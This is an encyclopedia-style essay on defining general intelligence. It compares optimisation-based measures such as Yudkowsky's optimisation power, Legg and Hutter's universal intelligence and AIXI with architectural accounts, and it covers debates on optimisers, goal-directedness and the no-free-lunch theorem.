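# Defining General Intelligence: Optimisation Across Domains or a Particular Cognitive Architecture

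## What is a definition of general intelligence supposed to capture?

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and act competently in a wide range of domains, including ones the system was not prepared for. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what this capacity consists in. One family of definitions, the optimisation account, is based on results: a system is generally intelligent to the extent that it steers events towards its goals in many different settings with limited resources. The architecture account instead ties general intelligence to a particular internal organisation of interacting parts, such as memories, senses and processes of reasoning.

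### Bees, beavers and people

Bees build hives and beavers build dams using instincts that evolved for the purpose, and neither can build what the other builds. People evolved neither instinct, yet someone who has watched both animals can build a dam and use the honeycomb pattern to strengthen it. People also prove theorems and send probes to other planets, which none of their ancestors on the savanna did. Chimpanzees, which share most of their DNA with humans and have brains about a third of the size, do none of these things.

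So some difference between the two brains lets humans learn domain after domain without a separate instinct for each. This is what needs explaining, and it helps that the description doesn't specify a mechanism, since the difference could be one new procedure, a dozen improvements to old ones, or mostly extra neurons. Including a mechanism in the definition at this stage would mean choosing an explanation before investigating.

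A critic can dispute this comparison by arguing that chimpanzees are already general, because they predict what they will see and feel, act on the prediction in real time and learn from their mistakes. On this view, humans do the same things better, as a doctoral student is cleverer than a child without being more general. The objection is a fair reminder that generality comes in degrees and that chimpanzees have a good deal of it, but people still enter many domains that chimpanzees never do.

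Culture is the other complication. In 2006 Eric Baum, who had written a book on the nature of thought, argued to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that language was enough to explain the gap between humans and apes, because it let people pass on ways of thinking and improve them over generations. In *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, Yudkowsky (2006) accepted much of this. He wrote that a human who grew up in isolation might not be much more than a chimpanzee, and that much of the mind's "software" may well be cultural. But he noted that Kanzi, a bonobo who picked up parts of human communication, was not going to enter college. Telling people to try to falsify their theories may teach them something about how to think, while carving the same words on a rock has no such effect. The argument shows that culture needs a brain able to use it, but how much of the gap each accounts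 for remains open.

### Breadth, level and perfection

People who use the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) tend to conflate breadth with human-level performance. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the usual three levels of AI before criticising them: narrow AI performs a fixed set of tasks in one domain, AGI is roughly human-level and flexible across many domains, and superintelligence exceeds humans in practically all of them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets a different standard in its charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

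A system's breadth and its level of performance can vary separately. Humans have evolved to walk, throw stones and outwit one another, and a machine without these abilities might be worse than a person at nearly everything but still able to learn an unfamiliar domain from scratch. Conversely, a large enough collection of separate expert programs might match people at every existing job but be unable to do one invented next year.

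IQ tests rank people against one another, and psychologists summarise the correlations between scores in a statistical quantity called the general factor. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gives an evolutionary reason why differences between people are a poor guide to what makes people intelligent at all. Suppose that an eye needs five genes, for retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and that each occurs independently in 20% of a population. The chance that an individual has all five is then 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. Selection can hardly favour a sixth gene that is useful only to individuals who already have the other five. Complex organs therefore evolve only where nearly every member of the species has the necessary genes, and the differences between individuals are small compared with what they share. He concludes that AI researchers should aim at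 what separates a human from an amoeba. The argument assumes that general intelligence is a complex organ of this kind. Someone who thinks the human advantage comes mainly from having more neurons need not accept that assumption.

A general intelligence also need not be good at everything. For example, a cryptographic hash function is a scrambling procedure that is easy to run but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If a long random string is scrambled this way, a trivial program that already stores the string can output it, while a far more capable mind that has never seen the string cannot recover it.

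Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long worked at Meta, draws a stronger conclusion from human limits. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and people only seem general to themselves. His example is chess, which humans play badly because they lack the memory and speed to search the tree of possible moves. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, LeCun and his co-authors (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also ask whether humans are truly general, and propose that AI researchers aim at superhuman specialists that learn whatever is important. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. He said any finite system must specialise to some extent, but the brain's architecture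 could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

Hassabis is right about the confusion. Bad chess is evidence against perfection, and it doesn't undermine the contrast with the bee. However, his own criterion is too easy to meet. Given unlimited time, a program that blindly tries every possible program until one fits the data can also learn anything computable. Whatever separates people from bees has to be apparent under realistic limits on time, memory and experience.

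### A person learning to drive

Six terms recur in these disputes, and a learner driver can illustrate all of them. A *domain* is a field of problems with its own regularities. Driving is a domain in which, for example, cars take longer to stop on wet roads and other drivers mostly obey the lights. A *subsystem* is a part of a mind that performs an internal function, such as the memory system that stores the learner's recent near miss. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper compares subsystems to the heart, which supplies the body with oxygen and is not specialised for hunting. Removing the heart stops the whole body from working, rather than only slowing the animal's hunting. Similarly, the learner has no subsystem for driving, but she needs several of her subsystems to learn to drive.

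A *cognitive ability* is a capacity that a person uses in many tasks. For example, a learner driver uses working memory, which holds a few items in mind for a few seconds, to keep track of a cyclist on her left while she checks the mirror. She also uses it to cook and play cards. *Domain competency* is skill in one domain, and it comes from cognitive abilities together with acquired expertise. After forty hours of lessons, she can drive a car but still can't fly an aeroplane.

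Her *cognitive architecture* is the relatively fixed organisation of her mind, meaning which memories and processes it has and how they connect. Learning to drive has changed it little. *Content* is what that architecture works on, and it has changed a lot. She now knows the rules of priority and has a concept of a blind spot, and at this moment she has the goal of reaching the supermarket and a thought about the van in front. The boundary between the two is not always sharp. Once she can change gear without paying attention, one could say either that she has more knowledge or that her mind works a little differently.

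### Three levels of description

The two accounts of general intelligence describe a mind at different levels. The standard way to distinguish such levels comes from David Marr, a British scientist who studied vision. Boza's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* reproduces the questions for each level from Marr's book *Vision*. The computational level concerns the goal of a computation, why it is appropriate, and the logic by which a system can carry it out. The next level concerns how the system represents its input and output, and the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, that turns one into the other. The implementation level concerns how the representation and algorithm take physical form.

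A pocket calculator and a child working on paper can both add 7 and 5 to get 12. The calculator typically uses binary digits, while the child uses decimal ones and carries the one. The calculator's procedure runs on silicon, and the child's on a brain, a pencil and paper. Someone who knows only the top-level description, that the system adds, cannot tell which of the two it is.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that Marr's top level covers why a system needs to compute a particular function and no other, as well as what the function's inputs and outputs are. Readers of Marr often miss the question of why, which can only be answered by looking at the environment and the tasks that arise in it.

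The optimisation account belongs at this top level. *What is Intelligence?*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, identifies intelligence with externally measurable performance, whether the system achieves it through consciousness, brute-force calculation or something else, on the grounds that people mostly care whether an AI can do a job or improve itself. The architecture account belongs lower, around representation and algorithm. LibreTexts' *Levelling the Field* locates it more precisely by adding architecture as a fourth level between algorithm and implementation.

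Neither account fits neatly at one level. MIRI wants to divide a system's success by the resources it used, which depend on the procedure and the hardware. Two calculators that give identical answers can differ greatly in speed and power consumption. Resource limits can be included at the computational level by treating them as part of the problem. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes one method that does this, rational analysis, which explains behaviour as the best response to an environment under limited resources. The architecture account also involves the computational level. We identify a heart by what it does, and if subsystems are like hearts, then each has a goal and a computational level of its own.

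### Wang's five kinds of definition

Marr's levels apply to any information-processing device. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the definitions that AI researchers actually use. Pei Wang, a computer scientist, first sets four criteria for a working definition: it should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. He then distinguishes five kinds, the first four of which SciPod summarises:

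- *Structure*: intelligence is what the human brain does, and the aim is to simulate the brain's structure faithfully.
- *Behaviour*: what counts is outward conduct, as in Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation.
- *Capability*: what counts is the ability to solve problems of practical interest.
- *Function*: intelligence is a set of abstract cognitive functions, such as searching, reasoning, learning and planning.
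- *Principle*: intelligence is conformity to some general rule, which very different systems could follow.

Wang's own definition of intelligence, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", is of the last kind. It concerns how a system copes with scarcity, and a system could cope sensibly and still fail at its task. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang in the same journal, accepts most of this but argues that task success should play a slightly larger role, because it does when people speak of intelligent animals and human experts.

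Neither of the two main accounts fits neatly into one of the five categories. The optimisation account is based on a system's capabilities but gives a single principle for judging them. The architecture account is closest to a function definition, but it also requires the functions to depend on one another in the right way. It becomes a structure definition only if it requires copying the brain.

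Wang's demand for a sharp boundary is also contestable. MIRI defends vague working definitions with the history of the self-driving car. In 1995 a car called Navlab crossed the United States under its own control for 98.2% of the trip, and engineers went on improving such vehicles without first settling whether that one qualified. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but those engineers agreed on what to measure, such as accident rates and the share of a journey completed without human help, while the choice of measure is a large part of the dispute over general intelligence.

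### One author, two definitions

Yudkowsky proposed both accounts. He announced the draft of the architectural one on 21 April 2002, and it appeared in print in 2007. In it he calls intelligence a "supersystem" of interdependent subsystems and describes five levels of organisation in the human mind. In 2008 he proposed instead that intelligence is efficient optimisation across domains.

Yudkowsky (2008) explained the change in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He wrote that the 2002 paper was really about how human intelligence evolved, although he had believed he was writing about AI. A reader, Emil Gilliam, had pointed out that the AI he described looked much like a human mind. Yudkowsky answered that engineers could not understand a completely alien design well enough to build it. He later came to see this answer as an excuse, likening it to the assumption, made by people who don't understand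 flight, that a flying machine needs feathers.

He got the idea from a science-fiction story he was trying to write. In the story, an imaginary physical effect forced a certain outcome to happen and thereby constrained the events leading up to it, with no thinking involved. He had previously contrasted human intelligence with natural selection, and this third case led him to ask what all three had in common. His answer was the optimisation process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He preferred this to talk of achieving goals because "goal" already implies a mind that wants something.

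That generalisation would also cover natural selection, an optimisation process that works in many domains but that few people would call intelligent. The word "efficient" in the 2008 definition excludes it, because selection needs enormous numbers of real trials, whereas an engineer can work out in advance that most designs will fail.

The change does not refute the earlier theory. In the 2006 message Yudkowsky still called the 2002 paper a decent hypothesis about *human* general intelligence. He gave up only the habit of calling intelligence "complex" without specifying the complexity, because he now thought the word explained no more than "magic". Even in the 2002 paper he granted that, for anyone who wants useful AI, the quality of the resulting intelligence matters and the means do not. One can therefore define general intelligence by optimisation and use an architectural theory to explain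 how humans satisfy that definition. The two accounts conflict only if someone claims that the right organisation is part of what general intelligence *is*, so that a system without it would lack general intelligence however well it performed.

### The same dispute about language models

Language models have made that claim a practical one. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs come closer to the desired ones. A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes by predicting one token after another. After this initial training, developers usually train it further, for example on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can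 check.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current models do. Johnson, writing for the University of California, where all four authors work, reports that they look for breadth across domains and real depth within them, but do not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like design, or superhuman ability. They rank the evidence in tiers, from adequate conversation through expert work in several fields to revolutionary discoveries, and say the best models have reached the first two.

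Two replies disagree with this for different reasons. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects that benchmarks test specific capabilities under controlled conditions, so success on them does not entail general intelligence. A supporter of the optimisation account could make the same objection and ask for broader tests. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which the models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence or understanding as well.

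Vannacci's argument is weaker because engineers understand only part of how trained models work. They know the training objective and the arithmetic that each unit performs, but this is rather like knowing that brains consist of firing neurons. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, says in Johnson's article that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Without one, it is hard to say whether the procedure inside a trained model is an alternative to intelligence or an instance of it.

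## How is intelligence measured as optimisation across domains?

The measure that Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 requires a preference ordering over possible outcomes and a count of them. For example, a gardener who can plant each of twenty beds with either beans or squash has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible arrangements. She prefers some to others because of shade, soil and what grew there last year. If 32 arrangements, including the one she chooses, are at least as good as her choice by her standards, she has hit a target that covers one in 32,768 of the possibilities.

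Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) converts this fraction into bits by taking minus its base-2 logarithm:

$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good as the one achieved}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

Since 32,768 is 2¹⁵, the gardener exerted 15 bits of optimisation power. Each extra bit halves the number of arrangements at least as good as the one found, and finding the single best arrangement would have required 20 bits.

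The formula uses only the ranking of outcomes. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why he does not simply compare how much utility two minds obtain. Utility is a number for how much a mind values an outcome, and adding 3 to all of a mind's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, does not change its preferences. A utility of seven for one mind therefore cannot be meaningfully compared with a utility of seven for another. It is easier to compare how rare an equally good result is.

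Someone who plants at random would still average about 1.4 bits, with an even chance of at least one bit and a one in four chance of at least two. A few bits from a single outcome are therefore weak evidence of skill, while 15 bits would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

### Choosing a baseline

Counting arrangements treats them all as equally likely before the gardener starts work, but real outcomes seldom are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if the system had not acted. Achieving the second best of eight equally likely outcomes then counts as 2 bits, because the default chance of doing at least that well was a quarter. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests comparing a system with a fixed reference agent, which could be one that does nothing.

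The result depends heavily on this baseline. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so getting one in the desert counts for more bits. That seems right, but somebody has to decide how likely tacos are in each place by default, and the reader suspects that choosing those probabilities is most of the problem.

Ranking also discards information. The second best of three outcomes earns the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The paper tried to fix this by measuring every outcome's utility from the worst one upwards. But then adding a dreadful outcome that had no chance of happening can push a system's score towards zero, because nearly all the credit goes to avoiding that outcome. The paper found no measure that solved both problems.

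### Deep Blue and natural selection

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It steered the board into the small set of positions in which it had won, against Kasparov's efforts, so its optimisation power was very high in chess, but it had none outside chess. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) observes that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, whereas engineers would have had to rework Deep Blue. This is why Yudkowsky requires optimisation to be *cross-domain*. He also wants to give credit for leaving the domain altogether. Outside a tournament, for example, taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand is a creative shortcut that a test confined to legal chess moves would miss.

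Natural selection optimises across many domains, unlike Deep Blue, and only the requirement of efficiency keeps it from counting as intelligent. Yudkowsky thinks that human engineers, given the same 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, would make products far superior to anything in biology.

If a measure of intelligence ignored resources, the best optimiser in any finite domain would usually be exhaustive search, which tries everything and keeps the best result. For example, a person who tests random plantings one at a time needs 32,768 attempts on average to find one as good as the gardener's, which scored 15 bits. If the gardener needed that many too, she has shown patience rather than skill, but if she drew up only three plans and chose the best, she knows something about gardens. Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Optimization* (2008), therefore suggests dividing a system's optimisation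 power by the resources it uses. Together with breadth, this gives his definition of intelligence as *efficient cross-domain optimisation*.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense. He recommended a production function, which relates output on a task to all the inputs and so shows how much a little more of each would add. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky admitted that the division was "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources.

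Dividing bits by operations gives a poor scale because bits are logarithmic and operations are not, as his own example shows. One mind gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion arithmetic operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations, yet he thinks the second is probably better designed. A comparison with blind search helps explain why. A program that could test one random candidate per operation would need about 2⁴⁰ operations, or 1.1 trillion, to reach 40 bits, so the first mind has hardly improved on guessing. To reach 80 bits, the program would need about 10²⁴ operations, some 600 billion times as many as the second mind used.

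Resources are also hard to add up. If a writer draws on a thousand memories to produce one essay, it is unclear how much she has used, because no memory can substitute for another. Economists use market prices to compare unlike things, but this method relies on the judgement of whoever sets the prices, and it can't be used to measure the intelligence of the whole economy. Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind would rank above another if it did better with the same resources, and some pairs of minds would have no ranking.

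He made a similar concession about domains. Some spaces of possibilities are easier to search than others, but the only absolute measure of easiness he could find was how long random guessing would take. On a smooth slope, natural selection moves downhill in small steps, while a person calculates where the slope leads and jumps there.

A reader named Toby turned this into an objection. Suppose one task is to output ten million binary digits in which every digit matches its neighbours. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. Another task is to output ten million digits that play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, even though composing the song is much harder than the first task, which takes only a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because the reader thinks of the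 short program without noticing any effort. For someone guessing whole strings and learning only whether each guess was right, the first task would be harder.

This supports the formula as a measure of how much an outcome has been narrowed down. It also means that bits alone do not measure the difficulty most people have in mind when they call a solution intelligent. Toby also asked which domains should count. They cannot all count equally because, by the no-free-lunch theorems, roughly no method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky's definition requires breadth but gives no rule for combining results from different domains into one score.

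### Universal intelligence

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published such a rule the year before. They surveyed psychologists' definitions of intelligence, summarised them in the sentence "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed each part of it mathematically.

An *agent* in their framework is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. An *environment* responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed each round, and the agent gets a reward if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess. These definitions don't depend on how the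 agent works, so it could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

The reward signal defines the agent's goal, but comparing agents also requires deciding how much early rewards matter. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, but the explorer catches up at round 640 and leads from then on. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how much early and late rewards count, and an agent's expected total reward there, written V, lies between 0 and 1.

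Legg and Hutter combine every environment that a computer program could describe. Since there are infinitely many, they can't weight them all equally, so they give simpler ones more weight. An environment's complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. K depends somewhat on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language the program is written in.

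Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the universal intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where E is the set of environments, μ is one of them, and V is the agent's expected reward there.

The preference for simplicity is Occam's razor, the principle of favouring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 for the fifth. Test-setters mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter infer that applying Occam's razor is part of what people mean by intelligence.

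They accept that the razor sometimes fails. In another of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Saying yes wins the note and saying no loses it, but anyone who says yes to the thirteenth is shot. A sensible player would keep saying yes and die, while a less intelligent one might survive. Because the measure averages over environments, agents score well for choices that would usually succeed, even if those choices fail in a particular case.

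### A case with three environments

Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest and nothing in the others. A generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
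| **Weighted total** | | **0.25** | **0.244** |

The specialist scores slightly higher than the generalist, although it fails in two of the three environments. The generalist would need to score about 0.615 in every environment to overtake it. The specialist leads only because of the weights. If the three environments counted equally, it would average 0.33 and the generalist 0.6. A specialist that mastered only the most complex environment would score 0.031.

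Even perfect chess adds very little to Deep Blue's total, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that records which actions have led to reward after which observations and repeats the best one 90% of the time. Such a learner can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. It does better if it remembers two steps back, and better still if it also plans two steps ahead. Planning helps, for example, on a playground slide where climbing brings no reward and sliding down brings much more than resting at the bottom. A learner that looks only at the next reward will mostly stay at the bottom.

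An environment can be complex without being difficult, since one with a long description can still give the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by description length because they want their measure to favour agents that model the world correctly.

The weighting is nevertheless the most disputed part of the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which comes from research on making decisions with missing data, supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. Legg and Hutter are themselves unsure whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain deals with information from human senses. If people did not, the definition would fail to capture the contrast between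 people and other animals that it was supposed to explain.

### AIXI, the ideal agent

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction. It starts by giving every computable environment the weight in the formula above. After each observation, it discards the environments that the observation rules out and reweights the others by how well they predicted it. It then considers every possible future course of events and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

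Suppose AIXI observes something that is impossible in the simplest of the three example environments and certain in the other two. The remaining weights are 0.125 and 0.03125, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI now gives the 3-bit environment a probability of 0.8 and the 5-bit environment 0.2. If going left earns a reward of 0.5 in the 3-bit environment and nothing in the 5-bit one, its expected reward is 0.4. If going right earns 1 in the 5-bit environment and nothing in the 3-bit one, its expected reward is 0.2. AIXI therefore goes left, and it gets nothing if it is in the 5-bit environment.

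No computer can run this procedure on the full set of environments, because no program can calculate K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest one with a given output, one would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of these run for a very long time, and there is no general method for determining whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Searching for longer can turn up shorter programs, but may never confirm that one of them is the shortest. Even with the true values of K, weighing up every possible future would take far too much computation.

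The same obstacle makes universal intelligence impossible to calculate exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable" and say that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter defend the definition by comparing it with mathematical randomness. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They think it is better to define the ideal and accept that tests only approximate it. This is a good argument against defining intelligence as a high score on any particular test, but it doesn't show that a finite sample of environments comes close to the ideal.

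AIXI also shows how far this measure is from measuring efficient optimisation. Legg and Hutter penalise an agent that needs many rounds to learn, since it misses early rewards, but they don't count the computation it does between rounds, as Yudkowsky would. MIRI has suggested combining the two ideas by using a standard set of goals and environments, weighted towards those people care about, with a penalty for using resources. An AI's ability to do science would then count for more than its ability to paint abstract art. This keeps the measure practical but makes the score depend on human interests.

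### Does a bottle cap optimise?

Legg and Hutter specify the goal, whereas Yudkowsky wants to recognise optimisation by observing a system, so he has to infer what the system prefers. But an observer could credit any object with a preference for whatever it happens to do. For example, thirty tosses of a coin produce one of about a billion possible strings of heads and tails. An observer who assumed that the coin preferred exactly that string would credit it with 30 bits of optimisation power.

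*Measuring Optimization Power* argues that attributing preferences to a system is justified only if it shortens the description of what happens. Thirty coin flips can produce about a billion different strings, so specifying which one the coin "wanted" takes 30 bits, as many as reporting the string itself. If a coin always lands heads, saying so describes its behaviour without mentioning preferences. Attributing a preference for winning to Deep Blue is useful because an opponent who can't predict its moves can still predict that it will win.

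In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, the AI researcher Daniel Filan (2018) tests definitions of this kind with an example that came largely from Abram Demski. A cap screwed onto a bottle keeps the water in far more reliably than a loose cap or no cap. If a system optimises any outcome that would be much less likely without it, then the cap is optimising the amount of water in the bottle. Filan thinks this is plainly wrong because the cap is a rigid object that someone designed to keep water in.

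Filan grants that the example is a weak objection to Yudkowsky, because "rigid object of a certain shape" is the simpler description. But this reply makes him uneasy, because a program might search for good solutions in a clumsy way that anyone with the source code could predict, and he would still want to call it an optimiser. He adds a harder case, his liver, which no one should describe as optimising his bank balance. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would raise the balance. The appeal to a simpler description helps less here, because a full account of the liver's chemistry is long and complicated.

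Filan concluded that a good definition of optimisation would refer to a system's internal workings, so that someone could check an algorithm for it before running the algorithm. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced such a definition.

Other definitions also rely on behaviour but require more of it. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) calls something an optimising system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of end states, and continues to do so when disturbed. One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of two by improving an estimate step by step. If someone changes the estimate partway through, the program still reaches the same answer. Likewise, a team building a house will replace a wall that a vandal removes. A bottle cap is not an optimising system by this definition,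 because it has no tendency to bring back a water molecule placed outside the bottle.

*Discovering Agents* makes a similar distinction using the example of a rock that is just the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

Flint deals with the liver less directly. He says that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system, and that the question of which part does the optimising need not have an answer, just as the question of whether the planet or the star does the orbiting need not have one. This avoids the absurd conclusion about the liver, but it makes the definition harder to use as a measure of intelligence, because a score has to be assigned to a particular agent.

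His definition is also broad enough to include a growing tree and even a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, though he regards the ball as a very weak case. A barrier will stop the ball, while a robot built to move it to the bottom can lift it over. A small change to the robot's memory can also give the robot a new destination, but no comparably small change can redirect a ball rolling on its own.

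Filan later found a case that goes wrong in the opposite direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines playing Go while a famous master, Shin Jinseo, stands unseen behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, so he would not count as trying to win under a definition that compares the result with what would happen in his absence. He thinks Flint's definition classifies him correctly, at least against a weaker opponent.

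### Measuring goal-directedness

Another reply is to estimate how probable it is that an object is optimising something. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of a system, as a *device* that maps inputs directly to outputs by a rule, or as an *agent* that optimises a stated function. It then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour. The paper illustrates the method with an object moving around a toy grid.

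The bottle cap does poorly as an agent in such a comparison, because "stays where it is" predicts everything it does. If an animal reaches the same corner of a grid however the walls are rearranged, a device description needs a new instruction for each arrangement, while the goal stays the same. The probabilities depend on how plausible each description seemed beforehand, so Orseau and colleagues call them subjective.

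*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. Given a known utility function, the method finds the most random behaviour that achieves each level of success the system could reach. Each of these behaviours serves as a model that assumes nothing about the system except its level of success. The score depends on how accurately the best model predicts the system's actual choices.

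For example, suppose someone puts hay at random on the left or right branch of a forked path, and a goat walks to it nine times out of ten. A model in which the goat goes to the hay with probability 0.9 predicts its choices better than a coin toss would, by about 0.53 bits per choice. Now suppose a second goat always turns left. It finds the hay half the time, and the most random behaviour with that success rate is a coin toss, so the model gives no improvement. The second goat is perfectly predictable, like the coin that always lands heads, but wanting hay does not explain its choices. Moving the hay distinguishes it from a goat that seeks hay, because it turns left wherever the hay is.

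All this requires someone to propose the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that objective measurement is impossible, because a score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. It also argues that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide which parts of the mechanism count. Yudkowsky had accepted some of this in 2008, when he wrote that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict people as if they were machinery, without needing to mention what they want.

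That makes it doubtful whether "optimiser" names a sharply bounded kind of thing. This is less of a problem for a definition of *general* intelligence, because such a definition can specify the goals. The cap succeeds at keeping water in a bottle, but it fails at winning a game, finding the hay or planning a garden, however it is described.

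## Can a measure of performance be neutral between domains?

Anyone who measures general intelligence by performance has to decide which problems to include and how much each one counts. If a measure includes every possible problem and counts them all equally, which might seem neutral, all methods of searching for a solution do equally well on average. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1997.

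### Where to dig a well

A village has three sites in a row where it could dig a well. Each site is either wet or dry, so there are eight possible maps, and the village can dig only two holes. Ann would dig the left site first and then the middle one. Beth would also start on the left, but if she found it dry she would try the right site next, because she expects dry ground to come in patches.

| Maps | Number of maps | Ann finds water | Beth finds water |
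|---|---|---|---|
| Middle site matches at least one neighbour | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Middle site differs from both neighbours | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **All maps** | **8** | **6** | **6** |

Beth's theory gains her one map in the first row and loses her one in the second. The theorem extends this to any finite set of options and results. Suppose two methods each get the same number of tries and never repeat an option. Across all possible ways of assigning results to options, both methods meet any given sequence of results equally often, so any way of scoring those results gives both methods the same average score. The theorem covers only the number of tries, so one method may still need far less computation than the other.

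If water near the village does lie in patches, the maps in the second row are rare and Beth has the better method. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that all the maps are equally likely. That is a strange assumption about the world, because people do learn from experience, and they couldn't if it were true. A complete list of answers for every combination of 40 yes-or-no inputs has 2⁴⁰ entries, about 1.1 trillion. Nearly all such lists have no pattern, so someone who had seen half of one would know nothing about the other half.

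The theorem does rule out calling one method better than another without assuming that some problems are more likely or matter more than others. Legg and Hutter make such an assumption when they give simpler environments more weight in their measure of universal intelligence.

### Changing the programming language

Those weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. In the previous section's example with three environments, the specialist, which had mastered only the 2-bit environment, beat the generalist by 0.25 to about 0.244. A different language could reverse that ranking.

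Suppose another language swaps the 2-bit and 3-bit codes. The specialist's environment now takes 3 bits to describe, so its score falls to 0.125. The generalist earns the same reward in both environments, so it still scores about 0.244. It now ranks above the specialist, although neither agent's behaviour has changed.

For many purposes the choice of language is harmless. An interpreter lets a program written in one language run in another, so switching languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant. A system that only predicts the next digit of a computable sequence, and gives simpler explanations more weight, may make more mistakes with another language. But the number of extra mistakes has a fixed limit, because the system eventually corrects its bias as it sees more data.

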